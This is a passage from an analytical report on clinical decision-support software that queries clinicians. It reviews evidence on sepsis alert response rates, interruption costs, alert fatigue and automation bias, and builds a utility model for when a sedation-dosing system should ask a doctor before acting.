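The study cannot show how much of the difference in deaths came from answering. It did not randomly assign clinicians to answer or ignore the alerts, and a clinician who confirms sepsis has both replied and recognised the disease. The comparison group includes alerts that nobody opened and alerts that a clinician opened and dismissed, perhaps wrongly. Some doctors must have already suspected sepsis and would have ordered the antibiotics without an alert.

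The patients probably differed too. Clinicians at these hospitals dismissed the alert more often when a patient with sepsis lacked the typical symptoms or was gravely ill in other ways. Gravely ill patients are more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert, so including them in the comparison group makes prompt confirmation look more effective than it is. A doctor who has time to answer an alert within three hours probably also has time to examine the patient properly. Statistical adjustment can correct for a patient's age or blood pressure, but not for how busy the doctor was at the time.

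Comparing patients whose clinicians received alerts with patients whose clinicians did not avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on who chose to reply. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 such studies and reports a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system. Good trials are scarce, though. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning systems, only three of which measured what happened to patients. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with around 60% under usual care. These results support sending alerts, but they don't show how much an individual reply helps, and none of the systems delayed an action of its own until a clinician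 replied.

### Most systems get far fewer answers

Clinicians respond to TREWS alerts unusually often. Henry and colleagues write that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to deal with them. Henry's team is behind TREWS and has an interest in this contrast, but reports from other hospitals fall at the lower end of the range or below it.

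The best-known low acknowledgement rate is for the sepsis model sold by Epic, whose electronic record many US hospitals use. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a critical care nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital group. In the first ten months of 2023, the model fired more than 140,000 alerts across the group, about 460 a day, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, repeats the 13% figure and attributes it to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model itself.

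The figure comes from AgileMD, which has a reason to publicise it because it makes eCART, the competing warning score that Yale adopted. Johnson also said that Yale's nurses complete the checks linked to eCART for more than 90% of the patients it flags. Completing a nursing check is a different task from acknowledging an alert, and Yale tracked how well staff complied with the new checks. Even so, if the figures are roughly right, staff in the same hospitals responded to one system and ignored another, so a low response rate is not a fixed habit of clinicians.

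The alerts at Ochsner Health in Louisiana were more like queries, because they led to a form with three yes/no questions. *Alert to Action* covers 14 of its hospitals between March and September 2022, excluding emergency departments and intensive care. Staff acted on 8.7% of the alerts in March and 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per patient fell. That is a low rate for such a short form, but it put Ochsner in the top tenth of Epic's users. Some clinicians may have gone straight to the patient without filling in the form, so the care was probably better than these percentages suggest. But a system that needs the answer before it can act would still be unable to act in those cases.

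One reason for the low rates is that the answer to a sepsis alert is usually "no". *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

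The study did not record whether staff replied. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many, according to the trade news site EHRIntelligence. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a 2026 study of doctors in training, found that many described the existing alerts as disruptive and unhelpful.

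Accuracy probably explains only part of the difference in response rates between TREWS and the other systems. The updated Epic model flags four to eight patients for each one who develops sepsis, while clinicians confirmed about one in three of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. These counts use different definitions of sepsis, but TREWS appears to be two or three times as accurate. Clinicians replied to it about seven times as often as Yale's staff acknowledged the Epic alerts. Repetition, the timing of the alert and whether the system takes the previous answer into account could all contribute to the remaining difference.

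The sedation query is more accurate than any of these alerts. With a belief of 0.7 in "awake", seven answers in ten would lead the system to lower the dose when it would otherwise have held it. Clinicians would see most of their answers change the dose, which should encourage them to reply. This prediction is untested and depends on the belief being accurate, because a system that overestimates the chance of "awake" will send queries whose answers mostly leave the dose unchanged.

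### Does it matter how the question arrives?

*Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-week study of two kinds of alert in a medical intensive care unit at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The unit's record viewer displayed a yellow icon beside any patient who met its criteria for severe sepsis. The researchers also sent simulated sepsis alerts to clinicians' pagers, at most three per shift. They instructed 12 volunteers, from a staff of about 40, to acknowledge both kinds of alert by email.

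Clinicians acknowledged 5 of the 148 alerts in the record viewer (3%), after a median of 274 minutes. They acknowledged 80 of the 156 pages (51%), after a median of two minutes. That median covers only the acknowledged pages, so clinicians acknowledged about a quarter of all pages within two minutes. A quarter of the page acknowledgments took more than 32 minutes.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the icon, which stayed on the screen for hours without making a sound and which staff may have seen without sending an email. The pages were tests, so no patient was waiting for a reply. But the volunteers had agreed to take part and received a reminder with full instructions the evening before each shift, so they were probably more attentive than their colleagues. The icon drew only five replies, too few to compare response times reliably. Still, these flaws do not easily explain a gap between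 3% and 51%. A system that needs an answer within the hour should not rely on a symbol in the record.

The table sets these results beside the sepsis systems above.

| Source | How clinicians received the question | What counted as a response | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | TREWS alert in the electronic record | Entering whether the patient had sepsis | 89% (53% within an hour) |
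| AgileMD | Epic sepsis alert at Yale | Acknowledging the alert | 13% |
| *Alert to Action* | Alert linked to three yes/no questions | Taking action on the alert | 8.7–12.2% |
| Harrison and colleagues | Icon in the intensive care record viewer | Email acknowledgement | 3% |
| Harrison and colleagues | Simulated alert by pager | Email acknowledgement | 51% |

The sedation query needs a response rate above 24%, and only two of the five rows exceed that. TREWS shows that an alert inside the record can work, so the channel is not the only thing that matters. However, staff at Mayo had been using the record viewer since 2012 and still preferred the pager for anything urgent.

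Many hospitals have replaced pagers with secure messaging, which lets staff text each other within the hospital's own system. *Effect of Smartphone-Based Messaging on Interns and Nurses* (Madabhushi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 61,057 messages between 25 interns (doctors in their first year of training) and 96 nurses on three wards of Tufts Medical Center in Boston. The median time to open a message was 35 seconds for interns and 26 seconds for nurses.

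These times are too short to use as they are, because the researchers left out every message read more than an hour after it arrived. They did this to stop a few extreme delays from distorting the results, and they don't report how many messages they left out. But a system that waits for an answer has to plan for queries that go unread that long. The study also excluded intensive care.

More importantly, a clinician may open a message without answering it right away. An intern who reads "Should this patient stay deeply sedated this morning?" after 35 seconds may be presenting another patient to a senior doctor, or may not know the answer. The researchers had no access to the content of the messages, so they could not tell which ones contained a question or how long the replies took.

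Reading times are still useful because they distinguish messages that clinicians haven't read from those they have read but not answered, which a simple response rate combines. If most clinicians open a message within a minute and half of them never reply, faster delivery will not help much. The question may be unclear, or it may have gone to someone who cannot answer it. Read receipts also help the software decide what to do while it waits for a reply, since an unopened message needs another recipient, while one opened ten minutes ago may only need more time.

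The messages in the Tufts study came from colleagues. A nurse who gets no reply can ask again in person, and the intern has to keep working with that nurse. Clinicians don't face the same social pressure to answer software, so they may respond to its queries more slowly than these figures suggest, even if the queries arrive through the same application.

### Reaching someone who knows

Time of day affects who receives a question and whether they can answer it. Clinicians were more likely to evaluate a TREWS alert within three hours if it appeared between 7 am and 3 pm. In the evening and at night, they were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who had sepsis, even after allowing for the patient's symptoms.

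Staffing is one plausible cause. At Tufts, 13 interns typically work during the day and two work from 6 pm to 7 am. If those two cover all the same patients, each has six or seven times as many as a daytime intern. The number of messages per intern peaked at 10 pm. It is unclear whether night staff also read messages more slowly, because the study's abstract reports the longest delays at 4 am, while its results section reports the shortest delays at that hour.

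When a query is about a goal, the change of staff matters more than how quickly someone reads it. The doctors in the sedation example agreed in the evening on the noon operation, and both may have gone home. A query at 6.30 am would reach a night doctor who is about to leave and may never have heard of the plan. At 7.30 it would reach a doctor who has just taken over and may have heard about the operation at handover. The second doctor is more likely to give a useful answer but has less time before the trial at eight. A system with access to the rota could choose the later time or, better, also send the query to the surgical team.

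Finding the right clinician to ask can be difficult. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes software that paged senior emergency doctors when a step in a patient's sepsis treatment was overdue. In a 35-day pilot it sent 371 pages, fewer than one per doctor per shift. Afterwards the developers had to change the routing so that pages went to the correct doctor for the patient. They also made patients easier to identify from the message, after doctors complained that it gave only a record number. In most of the 70 survey replies, doctors called the pages helpful, although those who disliked them may not have replied.

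Both faults would be serious in a query about sedation. A doctor asked about someone else's patient may ignore the question or, worse, answer from general principles that the patient should be awake.

Some hospitals avoid the problem by paying someone to receive the messages. At 21 hospitals in Northern California, Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses software that predicts when a patient will get worse. Its alerts go first to a regional team of specially trained nurses, who check the record and decide whether anyone needs to see the patient. If so, they contact a rapid response team at the hospital, which examines the patient and works with the doctor to decide what to do next. With the system in place, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% without it. As with TREWS, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

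This arrangement would suit a goal query in one respect, because a nurse can ring the ward, find out that the doctor is in theatre, ask who else was on duty the evening before, and keep trying until somebody knows. Reading the record first adds little here, because the nurse would see the same chart as the software, with no mention of the operation. A hospital would be paying for the nurse's repeated calls, and probably couldn't justify the expense for sedation queries alone.

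### Answers to questions about goals

No published study appears to measure how often clinicians answer a question from software about the goal of treatment, or how long they take. The studies above cover either alerts about a disease or messages between colleagues, and the researchers did not see the content of those messages.

The closest case is the German study described earlier, in which nurses explained why a patient's sedation differed from the recommended level. But the questions came from researchers, no decision was waiting on the reply, and the published figures don't include response times. Sometimes nobody had set a sedation goal, and prompting can't produce an answer in those cases.

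Hospital staff also routinely ask each other what they intended. A pharmacist who cannot make sense of a prescription calls the prescriber before dispensing the drug, and staff who code records for billing send doctors written questions when a diagnosis is unclear. The pharmacist's call is the better model for the sedation query because the pharmacist holds the drug until the prescriber replies. Response times for such calls would be more relevant than those for sepsis alerts, but they would probably overstate how quickly clinicians would answer the software, since a pharmacist can explain why the question matters and ask to speak to someone else.

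A doctor who receives a sepsis alert may need to examine the patient and look at test results before replying, while the surgeon who planned the noon operation can answer a goal question by typing "yes". However, perhaps two people know about the operation, whereas any competent doctor at the bedside can judge whether a patient has sepsis. Replies to a goal question are therefore likely to be either very quick or very slow, depending on whether the system reaches one of those two people first. An average response time would not show this split, so the developers should look at the share of queries answered before the decision is due.

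A hospital can measure that share before it lets the system adjust the pump. It could send the sedation query for a few weeks while clinicians continue to set the doses, and count the answers that arrive before the trial. If clinicians answer 40 of the first 100 queries in time, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is above the 24% needed. If they answer only 15, the hospital should improve the routing, or persuade doctors to record their plans, before it relies on clinicians to answer.

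## What does a question cost the clinician and other patients?

The sedation example has so far used an unsupported penalty of 1 point per query. A question takes the clinician time to read and answer. It also interrupts other work, which may lead to a mistake on another patient, and makes the clinician a little less likely to read the next question. Reading time is the easiest of these effects to measure and probably one of the smallest.

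### Answering and getting back to work

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. These interruptive alerts stop a clinician's on-screen work until the clinician responds. Hospital clinicians typically took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds to accept or close an alert, but 7.1 seconds when it required a typed reply or a choice from a menu, the sort of reply a query needs.

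In a study by Elias and colleagues, the median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on hospital alerts. The busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of all the alerts, but even they spent only about 13 minutes a month on them. These figures exclude drug-interaction alerts because the researchers could not time them. Elias and colleagues conclude that the time spent is unlikely to be what tires clinicians, and that the interruption probably matters more.

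Some of the harm comes after the clinician closes the message. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One described holding six pieces of information in mind and losing two when an alert appeared. The doctor then has to find those two again, and the alert log does not include the time this takes.

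In *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, Xia, Lew and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of clinicians' activity in the electronic record, covering about 50,000 workdays of 3,232 clinicians at 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois. Each additional secure message in a day was associated with 20 to 23 more seconds in the record, after adjusting for the number of patients. Every three or four additional messages were associated with one more switch between patients' charts.

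Xia and colleagues mainly studied conversational multitasking, or keeping several message conversations going at once. Clinicians spent 55 more minutes in the record and switched charts 42 more times on days when they had four or more conversations open at once than on days with no overlap. A typical day had 307 minutes in the record and 107 switches. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of messages, so handling conversations in parallel seems to add work beyond the messages themselves. But the researchers counted a conversation as open from its first message of the day to its last, even if the clinician had forgotten about it for hours in between.

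### How many messages already arrive

A question from the system adds to the many interruptions clinicians already face. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites figures of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency doctors and 3.9 for primary care doctors, from all sources.

In June 2024 an emergency department in Boston replaced its one-way pagers with a chat function inside the electronic record. *Changes in Communication after Transition from Paging to Collaborative Text Messaging* (Sarma, Leventhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the second half of 2023 with the second half of 2024. Before the change, the department's resident doctors received a median of 42 pages per eight- to nine-hour shift. Afterwards they received 107 messages in 28 conversation threads. That is a message about every five minutes, although the count includes replies such as "okay"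 and treats each line as a separate message.

Sarma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fewer threads may mean fewer separate interruptions, since several messages about one patient now sit together. Residents sent at least one message in 73% of threads, which is encouraging for a system that needs replies, but it is not a response rate. The researchers did not read the messages, so a resident who typed "thanks" counts as active, and some of the other 27% of threads may have needed no reply. Only 10% of threads began as automated notifications, and the researchers do not report how often residents replied to those.

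Messages also don't seem to replace telephone calls. *Secure Messaging and Telephone Use for Clinician-to-Clinician Communication* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,057 residents at one hospital in St Louis over six months. A resident who went from 25 messages in one month to 561 in another also spent 73 more minutes on the telephone. Some hospital jobs need more communication of every kind, and although the study adjusted for each resident's monthly rotation, this may not fully remove that effect. Still, a hospital should not assume that a query sent by text will save a call.

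### Mistakes on other patients

The most worrying possibility is that a query about one patient harms another. In *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (2024), Lou, Lew and colleagues looked for this in 75,546 workdays of 3,239 clinicians, from the same 14 hospitals and three months that Xia and colleagues later studied. They searched the record for cases where a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it, then places the same order for another patient within the next ten. This usually means the clinician started in the wrong chart and noticed.

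On a day with 61 messages, the odds of such an error were 10% higher than on a day with none, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1% to 20%. The errors were rare, occurring on 295 workdays, or 0.4% of the total. If the messages caused the whole difference, about 2,600 days with 61 messages each would produce one extra day with an error, or about one for every 150,000 messages.

The link was strongest for senior doctors, whose odds rose by 20%, and for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, at 18%. Trainee doctors handled the most messages but showed no link. Lou and colleagues suggest that people who message constantly may get better at it, though trainees may instead use messages differently. Trainees also had the largest increases in record time and chart switching in the study by Xia and colleagues, so those measures may be a poor guide to who makes mistakes.

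Neither study shows that messages cause errors. A day with several very sick patients brings more messages, but also more orders and so more chances to order for the wrong person. Both teams adjusted for the number of patients and for the ward, but they could not measure how complicated the patients were, partly because about 30% of messages were not linked to a patient. The number of times a clinician placed orders was much more strongly associated with errors than messaging was. The odds of an error were 2.65 times as high with 39 ordering sessions a day as with 6. In a few cases, the error may have come first, and a nurse or pharmacist who noticed the strange order sent a message about it.

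Experiments can separate the two explanations, because the researcher decides who gets interrupted. They have mostly found little effect. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* did not show that interruptions made doctors' diagnoses worse. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors listening to a medical student present a patient were interrupted with heart tracings to check for a major heart attack. Switching tasks did not affect how accurately they read the tracings. That result offers limited reassurance about queries, because it concerns the interrupting task, and the fear is that clinicians will do worse at the task they left.

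Observers on real wards report more harm. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* found that larger interruptions were associated with more errors and near errors, about 68% of which the nurses could correct themselves. A 2026 review, *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, found that interruptions were associated with heavier mental workload, slower work and poorer awareness of the situation, but only one of its studies linked them to more errors in the task. Interruptions plausibly cause some mistakes. The best available estimate of a single message's effect is tiny, although it covers only one kind of mistake.

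### Why clinicians stop reading

Clinicians who receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them are usually said to have alert fatigue. The term covers two ideas. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too many useless alerts to pick out the useful ones, or desensitised, so that any alert loses its effect with repetition.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who had received about 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine. The clinicians typically accepted about 19% of them. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made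 no difference.

Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeat reminders when they had dismissed the first one. Asking a question again is therefore unlikely to work if the clinician has already declined to answer it.

The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, not from following the same clinician through quiet and busy visits. Clinicians with more complicated patients receive more reminders and may have better reasons to refuse them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but some of this effect may remain. The finding is consistent with overload, but it doesn't prove that additional reminders make clinicians ignore the others.

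Evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in response, except to one for flu vaccination, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But they also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At Duke, clinicians spent ten seconds on a new blood pressure alert in its first two months and six seconds from the third month on. They may have learned the alert's layout or stopped reading it.

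The junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues seldom blamed the number of alerts alone. They complained about repeated or irrelevant alerts, and about several arriving at once, on top of pagers, emails, WhatsApp messages and telephone calls. They found some alerts useful as quick reminders even though they dismissed them almost every time, so a high dismissal rate does not prove fatigue.

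One of the doctors said that people assume an automated message is less urgent, which puts any query from software at a disadvantage. Another said of alerts sent to a whole team, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". If the sedation query goes to the surgical team as well as the intensive care doctor, each recipient may leave it to the others. Naming one person to reply would help.

Removing alerts doesn't always change what clinicians do. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey of doctors at one hospital, where 76% called the alerts helpful, 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had presumably taken up attention without affecting any decision. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in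 Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, reports mainly negative effects from the monitors' alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and some staff turned the alarms off.

### Which interruptions do clinicians accept?

Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Fifteen wrote orders and received the alerts, and the other seven helped design, approve or maintain the alerts.

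The clinicians accepted interruptions but wanted them to be in proportion to the danger. One was happy with an alert that blocked all other work if the safety risk was high, and another would tolerate false alarms for serious conditions. That tolerance has limits, since clinicians considered sepsis serious and still found the hospital's sepsis alerts almost universally unhelpful. They also wanted interruptions to suit what they were doing, since a doctor hurrying through a list of orders will click past nearly any alert.

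For less urgent matters, clinicians suggested a flag in the chart, a batch of alerts to clear together, or delivery in the afternoon, when they write their notes. The sedation query is not an emergency but cannot wait until the afternoon, so a visible message that the doctor can leave for ten minutes seems about right. Lou and colleagues point to research suggesting that interruptions are least burdensome just after someone finishes a task, such as when a doctor closes a chart or signs a note.

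Clinicians can miss advice shown in a quieter format. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, had 12 clinicians try the same heart failure advice as a pop-up and as a link at the side of the screen. The pop-up annoyed them, but seven of the 12 did not quickly notice the link. Some wanted both, with the link available all day and a pop-up only if nobody had dealt with the advice by a set time.

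A button for postponing the question does not necessarily save clinicians time. According to *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing a pop-up took them no less time than completing it, partly because the pop-up came back.

By contrast, several of the people who approve alerts at Brigham and Women's said that safety leaders preferred too many alerts to too few, for fear that someone would miss a dangerous event. One member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The hospital retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands. The number of alerts tends to grow because whoever requests a new one gets the protection it offers, while the clinicians who receive it bear the burden. The number of queries could grow for the same reason.

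The sample was small. The researchers emailed roughly 444 clinicians, and few volunteered. Those who did may have had stronger feelings about alerts than their colleagues.

### Putting the cost on the utility scale

Time is the easiest part of the cost to convert. In *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020) use a median of eight seconds for a doctor to process a drug-interaction alert and value the doctor's time at $108 to $234 an hour, so each alert costs $0.24 to $0.52. This estimate covers only the seconds on screen, and it would have to be converted from dollars to points for the sedation example.

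Suppose the unit's staff agree that a missed awakening trial is as bad as losing an hour of an intensive care doctor's time. A missed trial is worth 6 points, so one point equals ten minutes. Suppose too that the doctor needs half a minute to read and answer the query, which is generous by the standards of the Duke alerts, and two minutes to get back into the interrupted task, which is a guess. The total is two and a half minutes, or 0.25 points.

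Mistakes on other patients add almost nothing to the expected harm of asking a question. Even if messages caused the entire increase in wrong-patient orders, and each of those orders were as harmful as waking a patient just before surgery (50 points worse than leaving the patient asleep), one error per 150,000 messages would add about 0.0003 points per message. If errors of all kinds were 100 times as common, they would still add only 0.03.

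The effect on other questions is much larger. Suppose several queries like the one about sedation, each about a different patient, go to the same doctor one morning. Each is worth 4.2 points if the doctor answers in time. A doctor who receives only one query answers it in time on 53% of mornings, the rate for the Johns Hopkins sepsis alerts. As an illustration, suppose that chance falls by 30% with each additional query, a figure borrowed from Ancker and colleagues.

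| Queries that morning | Chance of a timely answer to each | Total value of the answers | Cost of the doctor's time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 37% | 3.1 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 26% | 3.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 18% | 3.1 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 13% | 2.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

Two queries are best. Sending a fourth lowers the total value of the answers, even without counting the doctor's time, because the doctor then answers fewer queries overall.

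A system with a fixed cost per question would miss this. It would value each query at 2.2 points, subtract 0.25 and send all five, expecting a net gain of nearly 10 points. It would get 1.4. The calculation goes wrong because it treats the chance of an answer as a fixed property of the doctor, when the system's own questions are lowering it. A better formula is

c = time cost + (fall in the chance of an answer × total value of the other questions)

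This formula gives a penalty of 0.25 points for the first query, 0.9 for the second and 1.2 for the third. The third query is worth only 1.1 points, so the system should not send it. The 1-point penalty in the earlier calculations is therefore about right for a doctor already dealing with one or two other queries, and too high for a doctor with none.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure, which comes from reminders in clinics and may not apply to queries in intensive care. If the chance of an answer fell by only 10% with each additional query, the best number would be seven. A hospital could estimate the real figure by comparing each doctor's answer rates on mornings with one query and mornings with several.

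The "other questions" in the formula include questions from other software too. If a sedation query causes the doctor to overlook a sepsis alert, the resulting loss should be attributed to the query, but the sedation system has no record of it. Only the hospital can count that loss, which is a reason for someone to schedule the questions from all systems together.

### When a question saves work

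Some interruptions are worthwhile. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. The pop-up first ran silently, recording cases without appearing on screen, and 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment. Once doctors could see it, 30% did. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to deal with it. The study was not a randomised trial, but advice on other care for sinusitis hardly changed, so it is less likely that doctors had improved in general.

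A more forceful interruption can also save money. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor called the laboratory. Doctors overrode only 3% of the blocks, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure excludes the time doctors spent on these calls.

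A message can also save clinicians from having to remember things. One of the Australian doctors wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because checking for them took up so much thought during the day. Several of the others said useful alerts saved them time.

The sedation query could work the same way. Without it, a careful nurse may ring the doctor before the trial to check the plan, and the respiratory therapist may ring again. If the system writes the doctor's answer into the record, neither needs to call. With the figures above, the query takes two and a half minutes of the doctor's time, so it saves as much time as it uses if it replaces a ten-minute round of calls on one morning in four. The nurse may save most of that time while the doctor is interrupted, and a doctor who never sees the benefit has less reason to reply. Showing the doctor that an answer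 has made a call unnecessary could help.

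## Can the clinician's answer be relied on?

Even a prompt reply may be wrong. A doctor may tap "yes" without reading, defer to the software's suggestion, or answer a question about a colleague's plan. These problems also weaken the off-switch argument, which assumes that the person answering can tell a good action from a bad one.

An answer to a question about a goal is correct if it matches what the team has decided, or what the patient wants if the choice belongs to the patient. The surgeon who planned the noon operation could hardly get it wrong except by confusing two patients, but other people on the unit easily could.

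### What a wrong answer does to the sedation example

Suppose the answer is right with probability r, whichever goal the team has. The system lowers the dose if the clinician replies that the patient need not stay asleep, and holds it otherwise. When the team wants the patient awake, the average score is 10r + 4(1 − r). When the team wants deep sedation, it is 10r − 40(1 − r). Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives

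0.7 × (4 + 6r) + 0.3 × (−40 + 50r) = 19.2r − 9.2

Holding the dose without asking scores 5.8, so

value of the question = 19.2r − 15

This gives 4.2 points for a clinician who is always right and 2.28 for one who is right nine times in ten. The value reaches zero at r = 15/19.2, or about 0.78. Below that, the system should hold the dose whatever the reply, so asking is worth nothing. At r = 0.75, a reply of "awake" raises the estimated probability of "awake" from 0.70 to 0.875, just short of the 0.89 needed to lower the dose. A system that followed the reply anyway would do worse than one that never asked, and at r = 0.7 it would lose an average of 1.56 points per morning.

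One wrong answer in ten removes almost half the value because a correct "awake" gains only 6 points over holding the dose, while a wrong one loses 50. For acting on "awake" to beat holding the dose, the answerer's odds of being right must exceed (0.3 × 50) / (0.7 × 6), or about 3.6 to 1. This threshold rises in proportion to the harm from a wrong answer. The table varies only the score for wrongly lowering the dose.

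| Score for a wrong lowering | Value of a perfect answer | Value if right 90% of the time | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 68% |
| −40 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 78% |
| −80 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 87% |
| −200 | 4.2 | 0 | 94% |

The exact size of the harm matters only if the clinician's answer could be wrong, in which case it determines whether asking has any value. For the most dangerous actions, the nearest doctor may not be reliable enough, and the system would have to contact the person who made the plan.

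### The doctor who does not know the plan

A single reliability figure can also be misleading, because the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. Let a be the share of "awake" mornings on which the clinician answers correctly, and m the share of "deep" mornings on which the clinician wrongly clears the patient for waking. The question is then worth 4.2a − 15m.

Suppose the query reaches a covering doctor, who is looking after the day team's patients overnight and has heard about the team's plans on half of all mornings. On the others, the doctor sees a stable patient with no operation in the record and replies that the patient can wake. The doctor answers correctly on every "awake" morning, so a is 1, but m is 0.5. The doctor is right 85% of the time, above the 78% in the simple formula, but the result is 4.2 − 7.5 = −3.3, so the system should ignore the reply.

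The doctor makes the same mistake the software would, because both rely on a record that omits the operation.

If the same doctor replied "I don't know" on the mornings without a handover, the query would be worth half of 4.2 points, or 2.1. The doctor would know no more than before, but the system could distinguish an informed answer from a guess and could ask someone else.

These proportions are invented, but the situation is plausible. On the Vietnamese units described earlier, sedation targets could lapse at the change of shift, so if the doctor taking over were asked for the team's goal, he or she might well give a personal one instead.

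### When the answer repeats the suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It matters if the query suggests an action, as in "This patient appears ready for an awakening trial. Lower the dose?" Suppose clinicians agree without checking on a share s of mornings and otherwise answer correctly. The query is then worth 4.2 − 15s, which falls to zero when s is 28%.

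Several experiments have found higher rates than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, an unusually high error rate. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

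Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. One group saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

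Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Half the cases in the flawed-advice group contained no planted error, so the loss on the other half was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Citing sources for a suggestion can make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians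 kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians may have judged the sources more favorably once the answer had persuaded them.

In the sedation example, the system could accurately cite a real protocol that recommends daily awakening trials and still give the wrong advice, because the protocol doesn't account for the noon operation. Other kinds of explanation may not help either. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

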